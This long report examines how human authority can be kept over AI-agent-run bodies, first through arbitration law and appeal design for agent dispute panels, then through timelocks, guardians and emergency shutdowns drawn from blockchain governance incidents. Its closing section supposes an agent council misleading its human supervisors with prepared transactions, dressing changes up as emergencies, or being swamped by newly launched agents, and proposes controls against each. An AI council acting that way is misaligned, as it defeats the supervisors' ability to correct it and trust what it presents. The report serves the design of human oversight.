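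The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that more than 170 countries have joined, governs enforcement abroad. If the bookkeeping firm's money is in another country, the buyer can ask that country's courts to enforce the award. Article V lets those courts refuse if the arbitration agreement was invalid, a party had no fair chance to present its case, the award went beyond what the parties submitted, or the tribunal or procedure was not the one they agreed on. The courts may also refuse if the award is not yet binding, a court in the country where it was made has annulled it, the law does not allow the subject to be arbitrated, or enforcement would violate public policy. A mistake about a deadline is not one of these grounds.

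English law gives parties more room to contest an award in court than the US Federal Arbitration Act, under which they cannot add an appeal on the merits. Under section 68 of England's Arbitration Act 1996, a party can challenge an award for a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice. Section 69 also lets a party appeal on a point of law with the court's permission, unless the parties have excluded such appeals. Most parties to international commercial arbitrations in London have excluded them, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*.

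| Route to court | What the loser must show | Would the misread deadline be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Arbitration Act, section 10 | Corruption, bias, a mishandled hearing or excess of powers | No |
| New York Convention, Article V | A listed defect in the agreement, procedure or award, or a conflict with public policy | No |
| English Act, section 68 | A serious irregularity and substantial injustice | Only if, for example, the panel gave the firm no chance to address the point |
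| English Act, section 69 | An error of law, with the court's permission | Perhaps, if the panel misinterpreted the contract; no, if it misread the delivery log |

The marketplace therefore has to provide its own appeal on the merits, which ordinary arbitration rules often do not offer. According to Mondaq, several rules of the American Arbitration Association allow an arbitrator who has issued an award to correct clerical or computational errors but not to reconsider the merits. Since 2013 the association has offered optional rules that let parties agree to appeal serious legal errors and clearly wrong findings of fact to a second panel. The marketplace's second panel would consist of humans.

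Setting aside an award helps less if another panel running on the same AI model rehears the case, because the new panel may repeat the mistake. The charter should send any case whose award is set aside to a human or a different model.

### The first AI arbitrator

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division opened an "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both parties must agree to use it. According to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026), the developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

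National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes a procedure in which the parties upload their documents and a human arbitrator takes the case unless they object. The AI system writes a summary, which both parties check for mistakes. The arbitrator reviews the summary and the parties' comments, and the system then drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award. The system therefore drafts for a human arbitrator and is not an agent-run body.

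The association reports that the tool saves 20–25% of the time and at least 35% of the cost of an ordinary documents-only case. It also projects that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of at least 40%. That is well above the reported time saving, so the projection needs confirmation from real cases. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the tool had not issued its first award by March 2026, and attributes this partly to the need for both parties' consent.

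AAA-ICDR had planned to extend its arbitration tool to other industries and larger claims during 2026. In March, it announced a separate simulator that gives one party a non-binding prediction in commercial and construction disputes (American Arbitration Association, 2026). But Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) still describes the tool for binding awards as limited to documents-only construction cases.

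### LaPaglia v. Valve: a challenge in the wrong court

The first challenge to an arbitration award over the arbitrator's alleged use of AI ended without a ruling on that issue. John LaPaglia lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the Steam computer game store, and petitioned a federal court in California in April 2025, arguing that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by outsourcing the decision to AI. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the 29-page award arrived over the winter holidays, 15 days after the final briefs. LaPaglia also alleged that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

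The award contained claims about the games industry that nobody had made in the arbitration, including one that the children's platform Roblox features horror. A clerk for LaPaglia's lawyer entered the paragraph with these claims into ChatGPT, and the output indicated that the wording suggested AI. Valve replied that LaPaglia had no other evidence of AI authorship, and that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer over citations fabricated by AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces both sides' arguments. ChatGPT's output was weak evidence, and the unexplained claims were better evidence that something had gone wrong, but a careless human could also have added them.

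In December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts power to hear a challenge. Since *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), those courts also cannot base that power on the subject of the underlying dispute. LaPaglia had to show that the parties came from different states and that more than $75,000 was at stake, but the amount fell short.

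In a domestic case, the bookkeeping firm's $4,000 dispute would also be too small for federal court, so the firm would have to use a state court. A party that chooses the wrong court can miss the deadline to challenge an award. The federal Act normally allows three months, and LaPaglia's case had lasted eight months when the judge dismissed it.

### ARIHQ: invented authorities or delegation?

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court decided such a challenge in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority, and a human arbitrator had dismissed the claim because the provider missed a 90-day deadline for written notice. The provider and its association asked the court to annul the award.

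They argued first that the deadline was unlawful, because parties in Quebec may not shorten a statutory limitation period by contract. The judge rejected this argument, writing that even if the arbitrator had misread the law, that would not justify annulment. Another arbitrator's contrary decision on the same issue did not help their case either.

The second argument succeeded. The only authorities the arbitrator cited for his own reasoning were an academic article, three court decisions and an arbitral award, and none of them existed. The judge concluded, on the balance of probabilities and without expert evidence, that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to an AI tool and failed to check the result. This breached the procedure the parties had agreed on, because they had chosen a particular person to decide. The judge annulled the award and ordered the parties to select a new arbitrator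 within 60 days.

Lawyers disagree about what decided the case. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) and Mayer Brown emphasise delegation. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* and Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* put more weight on the invented authorities. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, has denied delegating the decision. He told Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities and did not verify them.

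The judgment supports combining the two readings. Delegation was the breach, and the invented authorities were the evidence for it. They also showed that the breach mattered, since an arbitrator who had looked for the cases might have reconsidered. If Jeanniot's account is accurate, the judge inferred too much, but a party would still have reason to distrust reasoning that relied on invented authorities. The judge added that awards with wrong references or minor use of AI would not always be overturned.

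The two readings differ on an award that an AI system wrote without any mistakes. The award stands if the problem is invented authorities, but falls if the problem is delegation, because the parties expected a human to decide. Neither reading settles what happens when the parties chose agents from the start, as the marketplace's users did. The court's emphasis on the parties' choice would then favour upholding the panel's award, but its concern for public confidence in arbitration would not.

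The court also noted that a correct decision might survive a procedural breach like this one on an ordinary appeal. Setting aside can therefore overturn a correct award because of a procedural breach and leave a wrong one in place if the arbitrator followed the procedure.

### Is a ruling with no human arbitrator an award?

The argument that an agent panel's decision counts as arbitration rests on consent. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor Amy Schmitz says that the Federal Arbitration Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms. The Act does not clearly define arbitration, and American courts have given parties wide freedom over procedure. In 1994 the appeals judge Richard Posner wrote that parties could choose almost any procedure short of trial by battle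 or ordeal, and he expressed doubt only about a panel of three monkeys. A supporter of agent panels could also cite the New York Convention, which covers awards by "permanent arbitral bodies" as well as by arbitrators appointed for one case.

The opposing argument is that arbitration law is written for human arbitrators. Mayer Brown points out that France's code allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator. Under England's Act, an arbitrator's authority is personal and ends with the arbitrator's death. Schmitz herself calls enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award. Akin warns that a losing party could resist enforcement abroad by arguing that "arbitrators" did not make the award, or that AI adjudication violates public policy. Akin adds that even a human signature may not remove this risk.

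California has moved towards requiring human arbitrators with a new law, SB 574, which from January 2027 will forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an early draft would keep the American Arbitration Association's tool out of California cases. Mayer Brown considers the question open under the final text. ComplexDiscovery notes that the bill does not state what happens to an award if an arbitrator breaks the rule. It is also unclear how the ban would apply to a panel that never had a human member, because it addresses arbitrators who delegate. David Horton, another law professor, told Bloomberg Government that a complete state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

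What a court can do depends on whether the panel's ruling is an award. If it is, the bookkeeping firm must show a defect on the statutory list to overturn it. If it is not, the firm may be able to have the whole dispute heard afresh. Domain name disputes provide a precedent. Private panels decide who should hold a disputed web address, under a policy that the companies that register addresses have applied since 1999. A US appeals court held in 2003 that these rulings are not arbitration under the federal Act, so judges can decide the dispute for themselves. Refusing to treat agent rulings as awards could therefore increase human control over them.

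English courts usually hold parties to a contract that makes an expert's decision final, even if the expert made a mistake. A marketplace could make its panel's decisions similarly final by describing the panel as an expert rather than an arbitrator. A charter meant to preserve human authority should therefore state that users may take the merits of a dispute to court, in a form that the chosen country's law allows.

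The marketplace might try to settle the matter by having a supervisor sign every ruling, but supervisors who did nothing else would have only 43 seconds for each one. A court that followed ARIHQ could still see the rulings as delegated to the agents, despite the signatures.

### When the ruling has already taken effect

The ARIHQ applicants waited five and a half months from filing to judgment. If the bookkeeping firm waited as long, its 90-day suspension would end before a judge ruled, and the buyer might have spent the $4,000. Even if the firm won its appeal, the ruling might not restore what it had lost.

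Courts can limit this damage by pausing enforcement, which lawyers call a stay. During a challenge, Section 12 of the Federal Arbitration Act allows a judge to stay enforcement of an award, and an English court can order the loser to pay the disputed money into court. These powers work well when the winner needs a court's help to collect. But in the marketplace, software can move the money as soon as the panel rules, so the marketplace's own rules have to include the stay.

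Under the domain name policy, the current holder of an address can pause a panel's transfer order by filing a lawsuit, without persuading a judge to grant a stay. After the panel orders the transfer, the company that registers the address waits ten business days. If the holder sues in an agreed court within that time, the company leaves the address where it is until the case ends.

For money, the equivalent is escrow, in which the marketplace holds the disputed sum until the time for appeal has passed. Suppose there are 10,000 awards a day, averaging $400, and the marketplace holds each one for seven days. It would hold $28 million at any time. At 5% interest, the delay would cost about $1.4 million a year, or 38 cents per dispute. The burden is heavier for a small seller who needs the money to pay that week's wages, so the marketplace could release part of a payment early if the recipient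 provides security.

A duty to repay after a successful appeal is cheaper than escrow, but riskier. British construction law has used one since 1998. An adjudicator normally decides a payment dispute within 28 days, and the loser must pay at once, even if it intends to challenge the decision in court or arbitration. If the challenge succeeds, it gets the money back. Judges sometimes delay payment when the recipient is likely to be insolvent, because it probably couldn't repay. An agent can pass money on within seconds, so the marketplace would need to know the agent's responsible owner and hold a deposit from them.

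Suspension is harder to reverse than payment because a suspended seller can lose customers during the appeal, and escrow can't prevent that. The marketplace could let the bookkeeping firm keep trading during its appeal, but hold buyers' payments until each job is complete. That might be too dangerous when a seller is suspected of fraud. A supervisor could decide such cases within hours, and the marketplace could compensate sellers whose suspensions turn out to be wrong. Paying the compensation from its own funds would also give the marketplace a reason to improve the panel.

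Automatic stays attract appeals from parties who only want to delay enforcement. A seller facing suspension would appeal every ruling if each appeal let it keep trading for another month. The marketplace could end the stay when a supervisor first reviews the case, unless the appeal raises a serious argument.

### How many appeals twenty people can hear

The supervisors have 120 hours, or 7,200 minutes, a day. The table assumes that they spend all of it on appeals.

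| Share of rulings appealed | Appeals a day | Time per case with one reviewer | Time for each member of a three-person panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 144 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 72 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 5% | 500 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |

At a 1% appeal rate, one reviewer could read both sides of the bookkeeping dispute and check the contract. At 5%, the reviewer would have time to read little more than the ruling and the appeal. If the supervisors also spent an hour on each of the council's rule changes, a single reviewer's time per appeal would fall to 55 minutes at the 1% rate and 11 minutes at the 5% rate.

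NetX's panel of three would use up the available hours faster. If each member spent an hour on a case, the marketplace could hear 40 appeals a day, or 0.4% of its rulings. With a 1% appeal rate, the backlog would grow by 60 cases a day. After a week, 420 cases would be waiting, and a new appeal would take more than ten days to reach the front of the queue, well beyond the 72-hour limit.

The appeal rate is also unlikely to stay low by itself. People often accept a small loss because appealing is tedious, but an agent can write an appeal in seconds and has reason to whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. Ordinary arbitration already shows how a few organisers can create a large caseload. According to National Law Review's *Mass Arbitration Is Not Slowing Down* (2026), the American Arbitration Association received about 280,000 individual demands from 92 mass campaigns in 2024 and just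 under 105,000 from 88 campaigns in 2025.

### Fees, permission and test cases

A fee discourages weak appeals. If the fee is not refundable, an appeal is worthwhile when pS > f, where p is the chance of winning, S is the amount at stake and f is the fee. With a $25 fee, an agent with a 5% chance of winning will appeal only if more than $500 is at stake. But the fee also deters a seller with a 60% chance of recovering $40, because the expected recovery is only $24.

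Refunding the fee to successful appellants solves most of this problem. Appellants then lose the fee only if the appeal fails, so an appeal is worthwhile when pS > (1 − p)f. The seller with the $40 claim now appeals, because the expected gain is $24 and the expected cost is $10. The agent with a 5% chance of winning still needs more than $475 at stake. The refund does not help an owner who cannot afford $25 upfront, and a fee large enough to deter a wealthy company may exclude everyone else.

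Charging the marketplace instead would protect poor appellants, but agents could then run up its fees by filing large numbers of appeals. In American consumer and employment arbitration, the business usually pays most of the filing fee, which may be a couple of thousand dollars per case. Lawyers who file thousands of claims together can therefore leave a business owing millions of dollars in fees before anyone considers whether the claims have merit.

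Requiring permission to appeal saves supervisors time without charging appellants a fee. Under section 69 of England's Arbitration Act 1996, a court gives permission only if the point of law substantially affects a party's rights and the tribunal was asked to decide it. The decision must also be obviously wrong, or the question must be of general public importance and the decision open to serious doubt. Suppose supervisors have 120 hours a day between them, receive 500 applications a day and spend five minutes on each. Screening takes 42 hours, and if they grant 10%, they have 94 minutes for each of the 50 appeals.

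Requiring permission to appeal shuts out people whose cases look weak in a five-minute review. A seller would often be refused if the panel's factual error was complicated, or if only the buyer's agent held the evidence. An English-style limit to points of law would also exclude a seller if the panel had misread the delivery log rather than the contract. The human supervisors have to decide who gets permission, because agents that decided this would control which of their own mistakes humans could see.

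Test cases suit appeals from agent panels because a single model can make the same mistake in hundreds of cases. Suppose 300 sellers appeal over the time-zone clause. Hearing each appeal for 72 minutes would take 360 hours. If the supervisors spent five hours on one representative case and then five minutes applying the answer to each of the others, they would finish in about 30 hours.

The other 299 sellers would lose the chance to argue the main point. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a US appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement with ticket buyers partly for this reason. Under the arbitration provider's rules, rulings in a few test cases would bind the remaining claimants, who had no right to know about those cases or take part in them. The marketplace could tell every affected seller about the test case, accept their written arguments, and let each explain why their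 facts differ. It should also let the supervisors decide the point even if the parties to the test case settle. Otherwise, a large buyer with hundreds of similar disputes could pay off the seller with the best case and leave the agents' reading in place for everyone else.

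## Delays, guardians and emergency shutdown in on-chain governance

If the marketplace's software pays out as soon as the agent panel rules, a human appeal may come too late to help the loser. Blockchain projects have had a similar problem with their own rule changes since at least 2016, because software puts those changes into effect without any official having to act. They have built three kinds of safeguard. A timelock forces a delay between the approval of a change and its execution. A guardian can cancel or pause, but not propose. An emergency shutdown closes the whole system and returns users' money. These are working systems that control large sums, but none of the cases below involved a council of AI agents, so they serve here as precedents.

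### How a vote turns into running code

Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, is a typical example of on-chain governance. Smart contracts hold the deposits and make the loans. Holders of Compound's token, COMP, vote on changes to the contracts in proportion to the tokens they hold. A group that governs itself this way is called a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO).

A Compound proposal contains the exact instructions that will run and a description for human readers. After a review period, token holders vote and a contract counts the votes. An approved proposal then waits in the timelock for 48 hours, after which anyone can trigger it. The lending contracts accept these instructions only from the timelock, which passes on whatever the holders approved, so nobody can block the result by refusing to carry it out.

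Many projects rely less on automatic execution. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) examined ten DAOs and found timelocks in only three. Four of the others used a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders sign. In those four, a few people control whether a vote moves treasury funds. They can decline to sign a harmful transaction, but they could also ignore the voters.

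### What a delay has to cover

A timelock helps only if it lasts longer than everything people must do before it ends:

delay > time to notice + time to understand + time to agree + time to act

A change goes unnoticed until someone with a reason to care looks at it, but alerts can shorten that time. According to *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023), Compound's community gets an automatic warning when one account gathers enough COMP to reach the governance thresholds. Understanding the change takes longer when its code is badly written or the harm is hard to see from reading it. Agreement takes longer when more people have to consent, and acting takes longer if they must first write a fix.

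Someone must also be able to cancel a change during the delay. Otherwise, the delay protects only those who can withdraw their money before the change takes effect. Sky, a lending and digital currency project formerly called MakerDAO, holds most approved changes for 48 hours. In May 2025, Sky (2025) proposed registering a contract called Protego, which lets its voters cancel a change during this delay. The changes in that proposal could take effect only on weekdays between 14:00 and 21:00 UTC, when staff were more likely to be watching.

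The delay must also apply to anyone who can rewrite the contracts. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes UPCX, a project that made its administrators wait seven days before withdrawing funds. The account that could upgrade the contracts could also remove the wait. An attacker who gained control of that account removed the wait, then took 18.4 million tokens in one transaction.

### Compound: a delay that held back the repair

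In September 2021, COMP holders approved Proposal 62, which changed how Compound distributed COMP rewards. Within hours of the change taking effect on 29 September, some users could claim far too much COMP, as The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported. About 280,000 COMP were at risk.

Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, wrote that no one had the controls to turn off the rewards and that any change needed a seven-day process, according to NewsBTC's *Compound Finance Suffers Bug*. Compound did have a guardian, a community-chosen group of four to six people, but it could pause only lending functions such as borrowing and transfers, not the rewards.

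Proposal 63 would have disabled the rewards temporarily, but Compound recorded it as cancelled on 6 October. Proposal 64, which passed with 1,037,107 votes in favour and none against, fixed the bug and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug appeared. Users drained more money in the meantime, according to Tally, which makes voting software for DAOs.

Holders had days to read Proposal 62 but evidently missed the bug, which became obvious only when money moved. The governance process then delayed a repair that no voter opposed. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, Compound had adopted this process to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through. Tally raised the possibility of shorter delays, which would have sped up the repair but made malicious changes easier. A guardian with the power to pause rewards would have contained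 the loss while keeping the delay in place.

### Beanstalk: a majority that lasted one transaction

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, had an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds vote pass a proposal and execute it immediately, as long as 24 hours had passed since its submission. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's assets and waited a day. The attacker then borrowed enough money to control 79% of the votes, approved the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loan (Halborn's *Explained*). The borrowed majority existed for only one transaction (Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*). Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million (CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*).

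The Beanstalk proposal was public for a day and nobody stopped it. It had no majority during that day, so even a careful reader could have dismissed it as hopeless. Once it had a majority, there was no time left to respond. A delay between approval and execution would have provided that time. Beanstalk could also have counted only voting power held at an earlier date, which would have made a last-minute loan useless.

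A warning before the vote can stop an attack if enough people are watching. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes a proposal that would have given an attacker control of the timelock at Indexed Finance, an investment project. Holders saw it and narrowly voted it down. They later gave control to a multisig run by former contributors, apparently preferring a few known people to a vote that an outsider might win next time.

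### Drift: two signatures and no delay

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had a five-member Security Council. Any two members could change the platform's administrator or its risk limits, and the change took effect immediately. Attackers posing as a trading firm met Drift's staff at conferences over several months and deposited more than $1 million of their own, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026). They then misled two members into signing transactions that handed over control of the platform.

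The attackers collected signatures from council members without stealing their keys. The signatures did not expire, so the attackers could choose when to use them. Drift replaced a council member on 27 March 2026, which voided those signatures, but the attackers seem to have obtained new ones by 30 March. On 1 April they took control and made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) puts the loss at $285.3 million.

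BlockSec concludes that a timelock would have allowed someone to block the transfer of control. BlockSec sells monitoring software, but the conclusion is reasonable, because an unexpected change of administrator is easy to recognise. Somebody would still have had to look, as Beanstalk's unused one-day delay shows. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, suggests delays of 24 to 72 hours and approval thresholds such as three of five or four of seven signers.

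A higher signature threshold makes deception harder but slows the response to an emergency. Suppose each signer has a 20% chance of being deceived and an 80% chance of being reachable within an hour, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Chance that enough signers are deceived | Chance that enough signers are reachable within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 94% |
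| 4 of 7 | 3% | 97% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.006% | 79% |

A four-of-seven threshold does better than three-of-five on both counts, so adding signers can help as much as raising the required share. The figures for deception understate the risk, because signers who know one another and use the same software may all fall for the same trick. A project can also set different thresholds for different actions. A mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken transfer of control, so a project might require two signatures to pause and nine to change the code.

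### Guardians who pause and councils that rewrite

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and examined 52 emergency interventions whose timing they could verify. They scored containment success as a percentage for each case, then averaged the scores.

| Who intervened | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average containment success |
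|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A council with delegated powers | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or wider community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The high figure for votes is misleading because, as Elem and Talmon note, these five cases are mostly recoveries or hybrids, and in some of them a smaller group had already frozen the money. They consider delegated councils the best compromise, but nine cases are too few to show that councils contain losses better than key holders do. The difference in speed is easier to believe, since larger groups take longer to agree.

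Their cost model weighs this speed against the risk of giving a small group so much power. The expected cost of an arrangement is

C + Σ p(T × D + B)

Here C is the constant burden that the power places on users, who must trust whoever holds it even if nobody uses it. For each kind of incident, p is its probability, T is the time to contain it, D is the damage per minute and B is the disruption from intervening.

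Suppose the marketplace has a 10% chance each year of a fault that pays out $10,000 a minute. The expected loss is $30,000 a year if key holders stop it in 30 minutes, $75,000 if a council takes 75 minutes, and about $10 million if stopping it requires a seven-day vote. If the council and key holders cause the same disruption, the council is the better choice when its standing cost is at least $45,000 a year lower. This model assumes that losses grow steadily, but Drift's attackers finished withdrawing in 12 minutes, less than half the time that key holders typically needed, so even a quick guardian might have saved little. Protection against an attack that fast has to come from a delay before the change takes effect.

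Emergency powers differ as much in what they allow as in who holds them.

| Project | Who holds the power | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | Four to six people chosen by the community | Pause borrowing, transfers and two other functions |
| Liqwid, a lending service | The core team, with one signature | Halt the market within 5–15 minutes if price data fail |
| Curve, an exchange | A delegated committee | Stop token rewards or pause a reserve, but not freeze deposits or withdrawals |
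| StakeWise, an investment service | Seven stakeholders, including the core team | Destroy tokens in one account and reissue them in another |
| Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum | Twelve elected members, of whom nine must sign | Replace the network's core contracts |

A guardian who can only pause cannot take anyone's money, though a long pause can still hurt users who need their money. The guardian also cannot repair anything, so the pause has to last until somebody with wider powers acts. StakeWise's group had a wider power, which it used in November 2025 to take back $20.7 million from a thief's account. The team then started a vote to give up that power.

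Giving up emergency powers can also be dangerous. Balancer, an exchange, let its power to pause certain pools expire after a fixed period so that users could rely on the code never changing. When an attacker struck in November 2025, Balancer could pause the newer pools but could not stop the theft from older ones, where that power had expired. Unlike a sunset clause that takes power from a rule-maker, this expiry removed a means of stopping attacks. Elem and Talmon recommend that a power to pause lapse only after the code passes set security tests, and that councils require periodic renewal.

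### Arbitrum's Security Council

In April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, an investment project, and moved some of it to Arbitrum. Two days later, Arbitrum's Security Council froze 30,766 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth about $71.1 million. The council acted with information from law enforcement about who stole the money, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

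Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council moved stolen money out of a thief's account in a single operation. The council replaced a core contract with a version that could act in the name of that account, moved the money to an address nobody controls, and restored the original contract. Only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders could then release the money.

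Most replies to the notice on Arbitrum's forum supported the freeze, but several objected to the power behind it. Robby Greenfield pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address that uses the contract, and that nothing limited this ability to recovering stolen funds. Others complained that the council had published no criteria for bypassing a vote and no rule on who may request a bypass. Another reply defended the freeze as a narrow use of authority because the holders still had to decide what happened to the money. That defense describes the council's conduct in this case but does not answer Greenfield's point about what the contracts let it do.

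Release took far longer than the freeze. The full procedure for such a vote takes about 49 days, according to the proposal text on Goverland:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Forum discussion | 7 |
| Preliminary vote | 7 |
| Wait before the binding vote | 3 |
| Binding vote | 14, or up to 16 |
| First waiting period | 8 |
| Transfer of the decision from Arbitrum to Ethereum | At least 7 |
| Second waiting period | 3 |

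The preliminary vote passed with 90.96% support (The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026)). By then, the lawyer Charlie Gerstein had used the forum thread *[Constitutional] AIP* to serve the DAO with a restraining notice on behalf of clients who hold US court judgments against North Korea, which investigators suspected of the theft. A court later allowed the vote to go ahead, but the Arbitrum Foundation told voters that the restraint would still apply to the money once it reached its new holder. Human courts can therefore reach funds that a DAO controls, at least when identifiable people and companies have to handle them.

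The slow procedure also gave people time to compare the proposal with its code. A reader of *[Constitutional] AIP* noticed that the transaction would move about 0.05 ETH less than the text stated. Another participant had written that the proposal looked good and voted for it. The difference was trivial, but it shows that people may approve code based on its description.

The council used the same kind of power again in October 2026, after a theft from the exchange Binance, moving 8,426 ETH and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens to a holding address. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that the vote on returning them reached quorum on 2 December, with a wait of at least 18 days to follow once voting closed. Under the proposal, Binance would cover the council members' legal costs and liabilities without limit (Coin Insider's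 *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*). Such protection makes members less afraid to act, but it also means the company that benefits from a freeze pays to defend those who ordered it.

Token holders elect the council in groups, called cohorts, which leave office in turn. Even this control over the council depends on code. Trail of Bits' *Offchain Labs Security Council Update* (2025), a security review of changes to the election contracts, found that an unnoticed duplicate nominee could prevent a cohort from being replaced.

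### A flaw in the timelock itself

In May 2026, Arbitrum learned of a mistake in one of its timelock contracts. An outsider could have used it to cut the link that carries approved changes from Arbitrum to Ethereum, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). Token holders could still have voted on changes to the core contracts, but their decisions would have had no effect until the Security Council restored the link. No user funds were at risk.

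Any such attempt would have had to wait seven days in a queue, where the council could stop it. The Foundation told the council about the flaw at 00:24 on 22 May, and the council completed a fix about 66 hours later, at 18:50 on 24 May. Signing and executing the prepared transaction took only the last 40 minutes. If someone had started an attack when the council was told, the seven-day wait would have left more than four days to spare, while a 48-hour delay would have been too short.

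An earlier emergency upgrade, in October 2025, took just over two hours from notice to completion (Arbitrum Foundation, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2025). A project that based its delay on that case would have been unprepared for the one in May. The flaw was in the timelock and the council could still act, which also shows why a timelock and a guardian work better together.

### Emergency shutdown at MakerDAO

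Timelocks and guardians offer little protection against the people who control them. MakerDAO, now Sky, therefore built an Emergency Shutdown Module that let a minority of token holders close the protocol without winning a vote. Once holders had deposited a set amount of MKR tokens in the module, anyone could trigger the shutdown, which immediately stopped new loans and began returning the assets backing Dai, the protocol's currency, to its users.

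The module destroyed the deposited tokens even if the shutdown never happened. This discouraged frivolous attempts but made those who acted bear the cost of protecting everyone. A higher deposit threshold would make it harder for a hostile minority to trigger a shutdown, but might be out of reach in a real emergency. MakerDAO (2022) polled holders on raising the threshold from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR.

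The module was also weak against a malicious majority, one of the threats it was meant to counter. Deposits were visible, so the minority's deposits had to reach the threshold before the majority could notice and vote to disable the module. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* warns that holders who deposited too few tokens would probably lose them for nothing, and advises them to coordinate in private first.

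The May 2025 vote disabled the module by setting the threshold to infinity, and Sky's documentation now describes it as deprecated. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit* reviewed the code for the change but excluded its economic consequences. Elem and Talmon say the module was disabled because it could be triggered maliciously and because so many positions would be hard to unwind. They found no major protocol whose governance had fully shut it down during a crisis. Protego, which cancels pending changes, does not replace the module because Sky's voters control it collectively, so a minority cannot use it against the rest.

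### What carries over to agent-run bodies

An agent council that publishes its rules as smart contracts, as in the AgentCity design, could use these safeguards almost unchanged. Other councils would need software that delays their rule changes in the same way. A token vote does not guarantee human authority in either case, because AI agents can hold tokens and a contract that counts tokens cannot verify that their owners are people. The power to cancel rule changes and shut down the system therefore has to belong to identified humans who hold the keys themselves.

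Suppose all twenty marketplace supervisors work the same six hours, and the council queues a rule change just after they leave. Nobody can notice it for 18 hours. If one supervisor then needs an hour to understand it and three need another two hours to agree to cancel it, cancelling takes 21 hours, and a 24-hour delay leaves only three hours to spare. Splitting the same twenty supervisors into four shifts of five would keep someone on duty at all times and leave about 21 hours to spare.

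A fixed delay, like a veto deadline, fails if the council queues more changes than the supervisors can read in that time. The timelock should therefore release no more changes each day than the supervisors have time to read.

Compound's experience suggests that any supervisor on duty should be able to pause any rule that moves money, without waiting for the delay. The pause should cover every function that humans have not exempted, because Compound's guardian could pause only the functions on a list, and the faulty one was missing. Restoring the last version that humans approved could be almost as quick. A new repair the council writes should wait like any other change, because otherwise the council could call any change an emergency. Losses that happen within seconds need automatic halts, since no person can react in time.

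The Beanstalk attacker borrowed votes for one transaction, and an owner could do something similar by launching a thousand agents just before the council votes. The council should count votes only from agents that existed when the proposal appeared, and give each owner a single allocation of votes no matter how many agents that owner runs. The council should also be unable to change these rules.

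Drift's signers misunderstood what they were approving. A council that prepares transactions for its supervisors could mislead them in the same way, deliberately or by mistake. The supervisors' signing software should work out each transaction's effects independently of the council, and their signatures should expire within hours. Software could also refuse any request that changes who the supervisors are until most of them have confirmed it in a separate conversation.

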